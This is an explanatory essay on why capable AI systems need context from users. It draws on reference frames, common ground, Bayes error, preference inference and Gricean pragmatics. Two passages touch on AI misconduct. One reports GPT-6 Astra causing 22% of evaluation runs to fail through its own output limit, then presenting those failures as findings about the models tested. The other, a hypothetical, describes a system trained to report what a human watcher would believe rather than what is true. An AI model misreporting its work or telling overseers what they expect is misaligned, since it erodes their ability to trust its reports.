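# Why a capable AI system still needs context from its user: reference frames in human and machine communication

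## What a request leaves unsaid

People who ask for something put only part of the task into words, and leave the listener to fill in the rest from what the listener knows about them, their work and their habits. This is true whether the listener is a colleague or an AI system that edits files, writes software or sends messages on a user's behalf. The *request* is the words or other signals with which the user asks, and the *intended task* is what the user wants done. When the two differ, a listener can do the work without error and still do the wrong thing.

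Suppose a manager writes to such a system: "Clean up the customer spreadsheet before Friday's meeting." At least four tasks fit the words:

- (A) Tidy the formatting, so that the columns line up and the dates all look alike.
- (B) Remove duplicate rows, so that each customer appears once.
- (C) Delete lapsed customers, who no longer buy anything.
- (D) Strip out personal data, such as phone numbers, before sharing the file.

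Task A keeps every customer record, but Task C deletes records that would be needed if Friday's meeting is about winning back lapsed customers. If the manager meant D and the listener carries out A, phone numbers stay in a file that outsiders will read. Some of these readings are more likely than others, but the wording of the request doesn't rule any of them out.

People often leave information out of their requests. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators had a complete instruction to get across through a chat interface. They conveyed all of it 34% of the time.

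### Left of the car

The gap is easiest to see in talk about space, where one can draw the competing readings on paper. "The ball is left of the car" sounds complete, but a listener can't locate the ball without knowing what determines which way is left. The linguist Stephen Levinson (1996), in *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question*, sorted the ways languages set directions into three *frames of reference*, or coordinate systems.

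In the relative frame, directions depend on the viewer's left and right. A viewer who walks round to the far side of the car sees the ball to the right of the car. In the intrinsic frame, directions depend on the car's own sides. English speakers call the end that normally faces the direction of travel the front, and the car's left follows from that. The viewer can stand anywhere, but turning the car round changes which side the ball is on. In the absolute frame, speakers use fixed bearings, as in "the ball is north of the car", so the description stays true wherever the viewer stands and whichever way the car faces.

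In Levinson's formal account, an intrinsic or absolute relation, R(F, G), has two arguments, the figure F (the ball) and the ground G (the car). A relative relation, R(V, F, G), adds a third, the viewpoint V. The speaker's English sentence has words for F and G, but no word for V and none that marks which formula applies.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on such scenes. In one scene, a basketball is behind a car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of it from the viewpoint of a woman in the picture, and to the right of it from the car's own. All three descriptions are true. English speakers who don't specify a frame usually mean the camera's, but this is a convention, and conventions differ between languages even within the same frame. A tree has no front of its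 own, so English speakers treat the side facing them as the front, and a cat "in front of the tree" is between the speaker and the tree. In Hausa, a West African language, the corresponding sentence means that the cat is on the far side. Knowing the speaker's language is also not enough to tell which frame they mean. Levelt (1996) reports that, on the same task, some speakers consistently used a viewer-centred system and others an intrinsic one.

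Levinson and his colleagues ran an experiment whose instructions deliberately left the frame of reference open. They set out three model animals in a row on a table, all facing the same way, let a participant memorise the row, and took it away. About 45 seconds later, the participant turned round to a second table and had to rebuild the row exactly as it was. Participants could do this correctly in two ways, by keeping the animals facing the same side of their own bodies or by keeping them facing the same compass direction. Of the Dutch participants, whose language relies on left and right, 95% kept the same side in at least four trials out of five. The other participants, from Tenejapa in Mexico, spoke Tzeltal, which has no such viewer-centred terms. A Tzeltal speaker may ask for the "uphill" cup on a level table, where uphill means roughly south. Of these participants, 75% kept the compass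 direction, so their rows ran the opposite way from those of most Dutch participants.

The same omission occurs in the data used to train AI models. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of a man and a bag. "The bag is to the left of the man" is correct in the camera's frame, and "the bag is to the right of the man" is correct in the man's, but training captions rarely indicate which frame the writer meant. When the researchers withheld the images from one model, Qwen2.5VL-7B, its performance fell by 14.80% on tasks in the camera's frame but rose by 1.12% on tasks in other frames, so the images had not helped it with the latter.

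In *AlloEgo-VLM*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe a scene in both frames, because speakers often name neither. This helps with a question such as "Where is the plant?" It helps less when a robot has to fetch the plant "right of the sofa" and the sofa is facing the robot, because the two frames indicate opposite sides and the robot has to choose one.

### From directions to purposes

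Like "left" and "right", the manager's request depends on a background. In this wider sense, a *reference frame* is the background against which a speaker's words pick out one task or object. It includes the purpose of the work. If an outside agency is coming on Friday, D becomes the natural reading. It also includes the standard that applies, because a sheet that is clean enough for a colleague may not be clean enough for the board. Past requests are part of it too, since the manager may have sent the same message last quarter and been content with B. So are the company's conventions. In a sales department where "customer" means anyone who has bought something in the past year, lapsed customers don't belong in a customer spreadsheet, and C is routine.

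Working out the purpose behind a request is harder than working out a spatial frame of reference in at least one respect. Levinson counts three spatial frames in language, so a careful listener can consider each of them, but nobody has a comparable list of purposes.

"Reference-frame problem" is a descriptive label for this difficulty, not an established technical term. Chen and colleagues use "reference-frame ambiguity" only in the spatial sense, and *Frame of Reference* (2026), despite its title, is about shared information in dialogue. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a column in Communications of the ACM, comes closer to this difficulty with its "background of obviousness", the things people find too obvious to state, though its claim that machines cannot read context at all is out of date.

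### Context and common ground

*Context* is any information beyond the words of the request that bears on which task the user intends. The guest list for Friday's meeting is context, whether or not the listener has seen it. Writers on language have often left the term vague. Herbert Clark complained in *Using Language* (1996) that with an undefined notion of context "anything is possible".

*Common ground* is narrower. It is what each party to a conversation knows or assumes and takes the others to know or assume. Stalnaker (2002), the philosopher who brought the notion into technical use, describes it as the background information that participants presume they share, and traces the expression to Paul Grice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) uses an example to distinguish it from information that people merely share. Betty e-mails Fred that she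 will be in town tomorrow, then separately sends Barney the same message. Both men have the information, but neither knows that the other has it. If she instead addresses one message to both of them, her visit is common ground between them.

Clark's preferred definition makes the difference exact by means of a shared basis, b. A proposition p is common ground for a group if three conditions hold:

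1. Every member has information that b holds.
2. b indicates to every member that every member has that information.
3. b indicates to the members that p.

Betty's joint e-mail is such a basis, but a calendar entry is not if the manager doesn't know that the AI system can read it. She and the system may both have the information that auditors are coming on Friday, yet she cannot count on the system having it when she chooses her words, and the system cannot treat her silence about the auditors as a hint.

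People build common ground as they talk, but each can only estimate it. Clark imagines himself on a beach with his son, looking at a shell. Clark believes they both take it for a snail shell, while his son believes they both take it for a conch. Nothing goes wrong until Clark later asks about "the snail shell" and his son replies, "What snail shell?"

### Ambiguity, underspecification and words such as "here"

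A request has *ambiguity* when it has two or more distinct readings. "Meet me at the bank" could refer to a riverbank or a financial bank. A request has *underspecification* when its meaning is clear but it leaves open choices the user cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The phrase is clear, but the listener does not know which city the speaker is going to.

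The manager's request has both problems. "Clean up" could mean four different tasks. Even if she settles on B, the listener still has to decide whether two rows with the same name but different e-mail addresses are duplicates and, if so, which one to keep.

The four tasks are distinct even if "clean up" has only one meaning, as a semanticist might argue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a word with one general meaning can look ambiguous when the things it covers fall into obvious groups. "I ordered filet mignon" doesn't specify whether the meat should come cooked or raw, but that doesn't give "filet mignon" two meanings. A diner will still send back the raw meat that a butcher's customer would accept. The semantic question is a fair one, but the answer makes no difference to a manager who finds half her rows missing.

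Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, use "underspecification" more broadly, to mean leaving essential requirements out of a prompt, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". In their example, a developer's standing instructions for a trip advisor cover the task and the tone but not visas. When a traveller asks for a seven-day trip to China in July, one answer may mention entry requirements and another may not, and both follow the instructions.

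A listener cannot tell what some words refer to without facts about the speaker. Philosophers call words such as "here", "now" and "my" indexicals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* follows David Kaplan in giving such words two sorts of meaning, character and content. The character of "my" is a fixed rule that points to whoever is speaking, and its content on a given occasion is the person the rule picks out. This differs from the ambiguity of "bank", which has several meanings that a dictionary can list, because "my" always follows one rule and only its content changes with the speaker. A listener who does not know who wrote "save it in my folder" therefore cannot tell which folder to use. Similarly, the listener needs to know when the manager wrote her request to tell which date she meant by "Friday".

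Even knowing the time and place may not be enough. Kaplan thought the extent of "here" and "now" depends on the speaker's intentions. "Everyone here" can mean everyone in a room or in a whole company. *Shifty Characters* discusses a further puzzle about recorded messages. On Kaplan's rule, "now" refers to the time of utterance or inscription, but a person who records "I am not here now" for an answering machine is there while recording it. Written instructions to software can raise the same problem. If the manager sets up a monthly job to "remove everyone who is inactive now", she may mean the day she wrote it or the day of each run.

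### Public words, private associations

*The Iceberg Theory of Meaning*, an essay on an online forum, compares a statement to an iceberg. The words are the visible tip, and the concepts and associations they call up, which differ from one mind to the next, are underwater. The setting and the identities of the people talking are also above the surface, and listeners use them to guess at what is below. The essay concludes that meaning is intrinsically subjective.

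One commenter objected that meaning is not purely subjective or inaccessible, "only hidden", because a speaker can elaborate and bring the listener closer to what the speaker meant. The author replied that words resemble a coded message that each person decodes by a slightly different method, and that if two methods give opposite results, the meaning must lie in the method. The author also granted that subjectivity is a matter of degree.

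The commenter seems to be right about requests. What the manager wants done with her spreadsheet is a fact about her, and one more sentence ("the auditors are getting a copy") would reveal most of it, although the listener has to interpret that sentence too. This account fits less well if she has not yet decided what she wants.

### The older "frame problem"

AI research has an older puzzle with a confusingly similar name, the frame problem. It goes back to McCarthy and Hayes's *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), and its technical form concerns logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules, one for the effect of painting an object and one for the effect of moving it. If a program paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden, it can deduce from these rules that the object is in the garden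 but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer can add a rule for each such non-effect, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N of them. Researchers have since more or less solved this technical problem with logics in which things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Philosophers adopted the name "frame problem" for the wider question of how a reasoner can tell what is relevant when anything might be. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, regards some of the objections now given that name as only superficially related to the original problem. The column in Communications of the ACM applies the name even more broadly, to the mistakes AI systems make in settings unlike their training.

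In both its technical and philosophical forms, the frame problem is about what changes, or what matters, when an agent acts. The manager's listener has a different problem, which is finding out what she wants done. Both problems arise in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. The relevant result depends on the robot's job. It could be that the robot can now fill the cup, if its job is to make tea, or that part of the shelf is now bare, if its job is to clean the cupboard. The example takes the job as given, but even a robot that tracked every consequence of moving the cup would still need to learn from its owner which job to do.

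## Why ability cannot replace missing information

Like the robot with the cup, a listener that edits spreadsheets better than any human expert may still not know which job to do. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Different users send the same request with different intended tasks.
2. These users differ in facts that the listener has not received.
3. Reasoning cannot create those facts.

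If all three are true, the listener will do the wrong thing for some of these users, however able it is.

### One sentence from a hundred managers

Suppose a hundred managers at different companies each write "Clean up the customer spreadsheet before Friday's meeting" and attach similar files. Sixty want tidier formatting, 20 want duplicates removed, 10 want lapsed customers deleted and 10 want personal data stripped out. These numbers are illustrative, and any split into more than one group would make the same point.

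The listener gets the same input a hundred times. Even if it draws every conclusion its evidence supports and knows these proportions exactly, the best it can do is carry out A every time, which is right for 60 managers and wrong for 40. Varying its choice would lower its accuracy. If it picked A 60% of the time, B 20% of the time and so on, it would match the manager's wish with probability 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 42%.

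*Entropy*, a quantity from information theory, measures how much the reasoner still has to learn. Finding out that something with probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits of information, so the result of a coin toss gives one bit and a one-in-four outcome gives two. Entropy is the average of this over all the possible outcomes:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

| Task | p | log₂(1/p) | p × log₂(1/p) |
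|---|---|---|---|
| A: tidy the formatting | 0.6 | 0.737 | 0.442 |
| B: remove duplicates | 0.2 | 2.322 | 0.464 |
| C: delete lapsed customers | 0.1 | 3.322 | 0.332 |
| D: strip out personal data | 0.1 | 3.322 | 0.332 |

The last column adds up to 1.57 bits. The total would be 2 bits if the four tasks were equally likely, and 0 if the listener were sure of the task. Entropy is also a lower limit on the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the task. A listener who asked "Is it A?", then if necessary "Is it B?" and "Is it C?", would need 1.6 questions on average, and no scheme could average fewer than 1.57.

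Entropy alone doesn't determine how many mistakes the perfect reasoner makes. If 60 managers wanted A and the other 40 all wanted B, the entropy would fall to 0.97 bits, but the reasoner would still be wrong about 40 managers.

### The lowest possible error

The calculation works for any set of requests. Let x stand for everything the listener has received, including the request, and let p(t | x) be the probability that the user intends task t, given x. This is the *posterior* probability, the one that applies after taking the evidence into account. A listener that responds to x by doing task g is right with probability p(g | x), which can't exceed the highest posterior probability of any task. Averaged over all the inputs, this gives

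lowest possible error = 1 − Σ p(x) × max p(t | x)

where the sum runs over inputs and the maximum over tasks. Statisticians call this the Bayes error. Suppose half of a listener's messages are the clean-up request and half are "Remove the duplicate rows", for which B has a posterior probability of 0.95. The lowest possible error is then 1 − (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95), or 22.5%.

The premise that reasoning cannot create the missing facts corresponds to a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If the listener can learn about the manager's intention only from her message and file, its conclusions can't contain more information about that intention than the message and file do. Thinking for longer can help it find information that is already there, such as a column headed "agency copy" that a hurried reader would miss. A more capable listener will therefore often make fewer mistakes, but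 its error rate can't fall below the Bayes error, the lowest rate possible with the information it has.

In one video game under development, characters jumped off a bridge into a river to shorten their route very slightly. The route-finding program received waypoints and the connections between them, but that data didn't show where the water was. A better search would still have sent the characters into the river. The program also needed data on the type of ground.

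Ability also helps in a way that the formula leaves out. The formula counts each result as right for only one task, but a skilled listener can sometimes produce a result that suits several kinds of user. For example, the listener could leave the original file alone and return two copies, one with tidy formatting and one that also has no duplicates. That would satisfy 80 of the hundred managers, if they don't mind choosing. The general version of the formula replaces the most probable task with the result that the most users would accept. Satisfying several kinds of user is harder when their tasks conflict, because a single file can't both keep the lapsed customers and omit them, and it is impossible when the listener has to do something it can't undo, such as sending an e-mail. Returning several versions also makes the manager choose between them after the work is done, when the listener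 could have asked which one the manager wanted before starting.

### The dark room and the river

Users can roughly test whether a request contains enough information by imagining that a stranger sent it and that they can see only what the model received. If they could not reliably produce the result they wanted from that alone, the model's failure is poor evidence that it lacks intelligence.

The request "Write unit tests for this function" often doesn't give the person in the dark room enough information. Unit tests are short programs that check one piece of code. The person can't tell whether the function comes from a hobby project, a university exercise or software a company relies on to run its business, and a good set of tests for one could be useless or excessive for another.

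A harder case is a variation on the old river-crossing puzzle. In the usual version, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of them. He can't leave the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat alone with the cabbage. Suppose a model receives a version with only a farmer, a goat and a boat. Some senders have misremembered the puzzle and want the standard seven-crossing solution. Others have changed it on purpose to test whether the model reads carefully, and want to hear that the farmer rows across with the goat. Either answer will disappoint one of these groups, so a critic who collects only the disappointments can make any model look stupid.

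Even so, the puzzle is a weak example of an unavoidable error, because a model can solve it as written and mention the classic version in two or three sentences. A model that gives the classic seven crossings as the answer to a puzzle with no wolf has made an error it could have avoided without any information about the sender.

The dark-room test is also less exact than the Bayes error. Users already know what they mean, so they will tend to find their requests clearer than a stranger would. If a request fails the test because a person couldn't recover the intention from the text, a model might still do so, since it has trained on far more text than anyone could read and may pick up hints that a person would miss. A model may also struggle with a request that passes, because people see text laid out on a page while a language model receives it as a sequence of chunks. A picture made of keyboard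 characters, for example, may be obvious to a person and hard for the model, although both have the same information.

### The new hire

Employers already accept that very able people need context. The software engineer Edward Yang, writing as ezyang in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, imagines a big technology company hiring a very experienced engineer to lead a project lasting several years. The engineer starts by reviewing what exists, reading the documentation, talking to people, shadowing the colleagues who handle outages and taking on a few small starter tasks.

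ezyang also has a smaller example, in which a user asks a coding agent for a calculator that runs from the command line. Most users would be baffled to get a test suite, a crash-reporting system and telemetry (code that sends usage data back to the developer) along with it. But if the user means to release the calculator to the public, leaving out the tests would be negligent. Telemetry would still be wildly inappropriate in an open-source calculator that never connects to a network, though it could make sense in a corporate tool whose users have all agreed to it. A senior engineer knows how to build all of these and which kinds of project need them. What the engineer can't work out from the words "implement a CLI calculator" is which kind of project this is.

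The comparison only partly supports the usual conclusion, because the new engineer does need context but gathers most of it without waiting for the employer to write it down.

### Better guesses about strangers

Experience with many requests helps an able listener a great deal, so someone might object that it hardly needs to know the individual user. Suppose a badly informed listener believes that most managers who write the sentence want lapsed customers deleted. It will be right for 10 managers in 100, and learning the true proportions would raise that to 60.

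Better knowledge of managers in general can't take the listener past 60, though. To do better, it has to divide the managers into smaller groups. It might learn, for example, that nearly all those preparing for an audit want duplicates removed. But to use that, it needs to know something about this particular manager, namely whether she is preparing for an audit.

One could go further and object that different users don't really send the same request. Two people almost never write the same thousand-word message, and even in a short one, the phrasing or the hour of sending may hint at the sender's purpose. This is a good reason to expect a low Bayes error for long, detailed messages, but the error can still be above zero, because the same person might have written the same words with a different purpose. If an agency had been coming on Friday, this manager might have written the same sentence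 and meant D. A longer message fits fewer purposes, but someone who wanted a slightly different result could still have written it word for word.

The argument depends on the premise that different users mean different things by the same words, which is true of only some requests. Practically everyone who asks "What is 17 times 23?" wants the same thing, and the same goes for many other requests people make of AI systems. The argument therefore can't show that a capable listener will misread requests in general.

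### Evidence in the surroundings

A listener that can see where the user lives or works can learn something about the user's wishes from how things already are. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm. In its main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. Alice has been moving around the room for some time and might well have broken the vase by now if she didn't care about vases, so the fact that it is intact is evidence that she does. The carpet provides no such evidence, since it would look the same whether or not she minded walking on it.

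The algorithm scores each state of the room by a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases. The weights, θ, represent what Alice cares about. She is assumed to choose almost at random when her options are about equally good, and nearly always to take the best one when it is much better than the rest. For any set of weights, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the past sequences of events that would have ended in the room as the robot finds it, s₀:

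p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), over all histories that end in s₀

It then looks for the weights that make the observed room most probable, while also taking account of a prior over the weights. Finally, it combines them with the weights for the explicit instruction, θ_spec, using a number λ to set the balance between the two:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

In small simulated worlds, a robot went around a vase and kept off a toy train's track. In another test, it had no instructions, but there were two apples in a basket near some apple trees, and it began to pick apples.

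Other results show that the surroundings can leave Alice's preferences unclear. When the vase stood far from any route she would have taken, it would have stayed intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about it and broke it. (The robot did avoid the vase when Shah and colleagues had it consider every possible starting point, because from some of these Alice would have had to pass the vase.) In another world, the robot found a toy train running and one battery gone. It inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked having batteries, since the evidence hardly distinguishes between the two wishes. The robot also needs to know how long Alice has been there to interpret two apples in a basket. They suggest that she wants apples if she has had only a few moments to pick them, but that she doesn't care much for them if she has had a hundred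 turns.

These experiments used simple worlds whose workings the robot already knew, with features the researchers had chosen by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the method by simulating backwards in time from the observed state. It too concluded that information from the environment "cannot completely replace reward supervision", meaning direct guidance from people about what they want.

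The state of the room is part of x, so the method is consistent with the data-processing inequality. It shows that a user can leave out many things without harm, especially the long list of things not to do. Shah and colleagues compare this list to the many non-effects in the frame problem.

The manager's spreadsheet also contains this kind of evidence. If it still lists customers who left ten years ago, she probably isn't in the habit of deleting them, so C becomes less likely. But she has asked for a change, and the file's present state is weak evidence of what she wants changed. Shah and colleagues ran into the same difficulty, because the preferences their algorithm infers usually favour leaving things alone, while the instruction usually calls for some change. They added the two together as a simple compromise, but suggest that the robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict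 and ask her.

### Shared concepts

A different objection draws on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, put forward by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. It holds that very different minds studying the same world will arrive at many of the same high-level concepts, because these concepts summarise the information that matters at a distance. Someone planning a garden needs to know how tall a tree will grow and how much shade it will cast, but not the position of every cell. If the hypothesis is right, a capable AI system might share the manager's concepts of a customer and a duplicate without anyone explaining them.

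Sharing the manager's concepts would remove one source of misunderstanding, because the listener could think of A, B, C and D as she does. But the listener couldn't tell from those concepts alone which of the four she wants. Even two colleagues who share every concept can disagree about what "clean up" meant this time.

If the hypothesis is wrong, the listener lacks even more information. Suppose an AI system represents the world as small moving parts where people see whole objects. To answer "How many trees are in the garden?" it has to translate its own categories into human ones, and the translation will lose detail. For example, someone with no concept of bacteria would understand a description of an infection only as a person coughing for no clear reason. Alignment researchers have often replied that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences that people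 do understand. That makes the loss of detail less worrying, but it doesn't show which translation people want.

For example, people might train a system to answer "Is there a cat in the room?" from video, using examples with correct answers. The system could learn to report whether there is a cat, or to report what a person who watched the video would believe. The two policies give the same answer on every example in which the camera worked properly, and different answers once somebody tampers with it. The trainers presumably want the first policy, but their examples fit both equally well, and making the system more intelligent wouldn't add information to the examples.

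### Fetching the facts

The most practical objection is that a capable system can look up the missing information itself. OpenAI's product page *GPT-6 Astra* lists updating customer records, organising a calendar and researching online among the model's abilities. A system that can open the manager's calendar can see who is coming on Friday.

Take a thousand managers in the same proportions as before, and suppose that an outside agency is on the guest list for 90% of those who want D and 5% of everyone else. The agency then appears on 135 guest lists, 90 of which belong to managers who want D. The listener should do D for these 135 managers and A for the other 865, of whom 570 want A. This is the right choice for 660 of the thousand managers, so checking the calendar cuts the lowest possible error from 40% to 34%. A few more facts of this kind could reduce it much further. Extra information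 can't raise the lowest possible error on average, because the listener can always ignore it.

This objection defeats a common version of the argument. The listener did not have the guest list when the manager wrote to it, but it got the list a minute later without anyone telling it anything. It learned who was coming from a new input, not by deduction. The new engineer also learns from new inputs in the first weeks of the job. If "ability" includes finding things out, it can make up for information missing from the request, provided the listener can access that information.

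Some of the information a system needs may be out of its reach. A manager may not have given it access to her calendar, or the decisive fact may have come up in a phone call that nobody wrote down. A model may have to talk to people to get what it needs, as ezyang observes, and some knowledge comes only with time. No engineer has experience of putting a feature into production until they have done it. The information may also not exist yet, because people often work out what they want by doing the task, as the software researcher Matuschak writes in *What kinds of learning will be valuable*. If a manager hasn't decided what to do about lapsed customers, a system can't find out what she wants, even with access to every file in the company.

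### Which claims survive

Some requests have only one likely reading, so the popular claim that an AI system always has to guess what its user means is too strong. Another popular claim, that the user has to supply the missing context, is also too strong, because the surroundings sometimes supply it and the system can sometimes look it up.

A listener with a fixed body of evidence can't get below the Bayes error, the lowest error rate possible with that evidence, by thinking harder. A more capable listener with the same evidence may come closer to that limit. It may also need fewer hints, because it can draw more from each, and it may think of ways to gather evidence that a less capable one would miss. Even so, the remaining error may be large, and the system may not act on an intention it has correctly understood.

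The argument also can't establish how large the error is for ordinary requests, because the 40% came from proportions chosen for illustration. In a real office, the error rate would depend on how much the managers' wishes vary and how much of that variation is visible to the system. It would also depend on which differences the managers care about, since a choice that makes no difference to them can't produce an error.

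### Missing context and missing skill

A system can also have all the information it needs and still do the work badly. Matuschak gives the example of asking GPT-4, now an old model, to translate a program from JavaScript into Python. GPT-4 made mistakes even though the original program contained everything the task required and there was an objectively right answer. A better model could avoid these mistakes. But in software design and urban planning, the user has to be able to communicate what they want.

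Tests on real office work show the two kinds of failure occurring together. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

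Relying on a first attempt looks like a failure of skill or working habits, since a model can check its work and try again without any information about Epoch. Reusing existing ideas is harder to classify. A model can look up what others have published, but it may have no way to find out which ideas Epoch's staff have already discussed and dropped. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which could reflect poor judgement or a failure to understand what Epoch counts as good.

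An earlier round of these tests has clearer cases. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. Astra limited how much text they could generate so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. Astra had set the limit itself, so it had the information it needed to recognise the mistake.

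In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from and still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. Hong and colleagues treat this as a weakness at picking up patterns from examples, which is probably right. But the comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the designer may have learned things about Epoch's taste by working there that the examples don't show. A fairer comparison, and a real version of the dark-room test, would use a good designer from outside Epoch working from the same examples.

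Another way to separate the causes is to supply the missing context and see which problems go away. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an informal trial of this with an older model. The researcher Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article he had already written, and gave it the data and a pointer to earlier posts as a style guide. The first draft had no graphs and no links to relevant sources. After Ho sent about forty comments over two rounds, the model added both, but the prose was still stilted, many inaccuracies remained and new problems had appeared. Ho thought the model was held back by its data analysis and graphing as well as by too little context about his preferences as a writer. More background might have helped it explain terms to his liking, but would have done little to stop it repeatedly putting labels in the wrong part of a graph.

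## How people work out what a speaker means

People often give one another incomplete requests, and the listener usually does what the speaker wanted. A human listener can't get below the Bayes error any more than a machine can, but people are good at inferring what a speaker means from why they chose these words over others. When that isn't enough, they talk to the speaker and get information that the request didn't contain.

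### Conclusions from what someone says

The philosopher Paul Grice started from the observation that conversations are usually cooperative to some degree. Under his Cooperative Principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains, speakers should contribute what the conversation needs at that point, given its accepted purpose. Grice added more specific rules, called maxims, which *Grice's System* lists under four headings:

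- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have too little evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Listeners expect speakers to follow these maxims, so a remark that seems to break one needs an explanation. Suppose a driver says "I am out of petrol" and a passer-by replies "There is a garage around the corner." Taken literally, the reply only gives the location of a building. The driver can get more out of it by reasoning as follows:

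1. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was closed or had no petrol to sell.
2. Nothing suggests that the passer-by has stopped cooperating.
3. The passer-by therefore thinks that the garage is open and sells petrol.
4. The passer-by knows that the driver can work this out and has done nothing to prevent it, so this is part of what the passer-by means.

Grice called such a conclusion a *conversational implicature*. The definition in *Grice on Implicature* also requires the speaker to think that both people know the listener can work it out. If the passer-by hadn't heard the driver and was giving directions to someone else, the same words would imply nothing about petrol.

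A speaker can also cancel an implicature. They can say "There is a garage around the corner, but it may be closed" without contradicting themselves. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker's wording hints at doubt about whether they see something red, but they can add that they don't mean to suggest any doubt. An implicature is therefore a good guess about what the speaker means, which the next sentence may overturn.

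The maxims help only a little in interpreting "Clean up the customer spreadsheet before Friday's meeting." The manager mentioned the meeting, so it presumably matters, but she may have mentioned it only to set a deadline. The maxim of Quantity is even harder to apply, because how much information a request needs depends on what the listener already knows. If the manager thinks the listener has heard about the outside agency, she follows the maxim by leaving it out.

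### Putting numbers on the inference

Grice's maxims don't specify how confident a listener should be. Frank and Goodman (2012) calculated this in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* using what researchers now call the Rational Speech Acts model. Its basic version has three layers of inference, as *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) explains. An imaginary *literal listener* takes words at face value, a speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, and a *pragmatic listener* reasons about the speaker's choice.

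Suppose there are three objects on a table: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker wants a listener to pick a particular one and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The speaker says "blue".

The literal listener rules out the green square and has no reason to prefer either blue object, so it assigns each a probability of 1/2.

The speaker uses each word with a probability proportional to its chance of leading the literal listener to the right object. A speaker who means the blue circle could say "blue", which would work with probability 1/2, or "circle", which would work with probability 1. These add up to 3/2, and dividing each by the total gives 1/3 for "blue" and 2/3 for "circle". For the blue square, "blue" and "square" would each work with probability 1/2, so the speaker is equally likely to use either. In general, the probability that a speaker who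 means object r uses word w is

P(w | r) = (1/|w|) / Σ (1/|w′|)

where |w| is the number of objects that w fits, and the sum runs over all the words that fit r.

| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener has heard "blue", so only the first column of numbers matters. If the three objects were equally likely beforehand, each has a prior probability of 1/3, and Bayes' rule gives

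P(blue square | "blue") = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 0) = 0.6

The blue circle gets the remaining 0.4. The listener leans towards the square because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle" and probably would have.

The formula for the speaker is a special case of a fuller model, in which each word has a utility U. This is the logarithm of the literal listener's probability for the intended object, minus the effort of saying the word. The speaker chooses each word with probability proportional to e^(αU), so a speaker with a higher α more reliably picks the word with the highest utility. Frank and Goodman set α to 1 and assumed that all words take equal effort. With an α of 2, the blue square's probability would rise from 0.6 to about 0.71.

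The prior can outweigh this reasoning. Suppose the speaker is three times as likely to want the circle as either square, perhaps because they have been talking about circles. The same calculation then gives the blue circle a probability of 2/3.

Frank and Goodman tested the model with 745 people online, divided into three groups. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. Another bet on which object a speaker meant by a word the participants didn't know, which measured the prior. The third bet on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". The model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the third group's average bets. The correlation was 0.87 without the cases in which the model predicted 0 or 100%. This is a fairer measure, because anyone can tell that "blue" doesn't refer to a green square. The bets were averaged over many people, so the results don't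 show that each listener reasons this way.

The calculation also depends on both people seeing the same objects, having the same words available and giving them the same meanings, and on the listener knowing that the speaker is trying to single out one object. Suppose the speaker is learning English and doesn't know the word "circle". "Blue" is the only word they have for the blue circle, so the right probabilities are 2/3 for the circle and 1/3 for the square. A listener who assumes that the speaker knows all four words will still favour the square, even if they reason correctly.

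Nobody has a list of the sentences the manager might have written instead of her request. A listener might argue that she would have written "anonymise" if she had wanted personal data removed. Her not using that word is good evidence against D only if it would have occurred to her as easily as "clean up".

### Making sure of being understood

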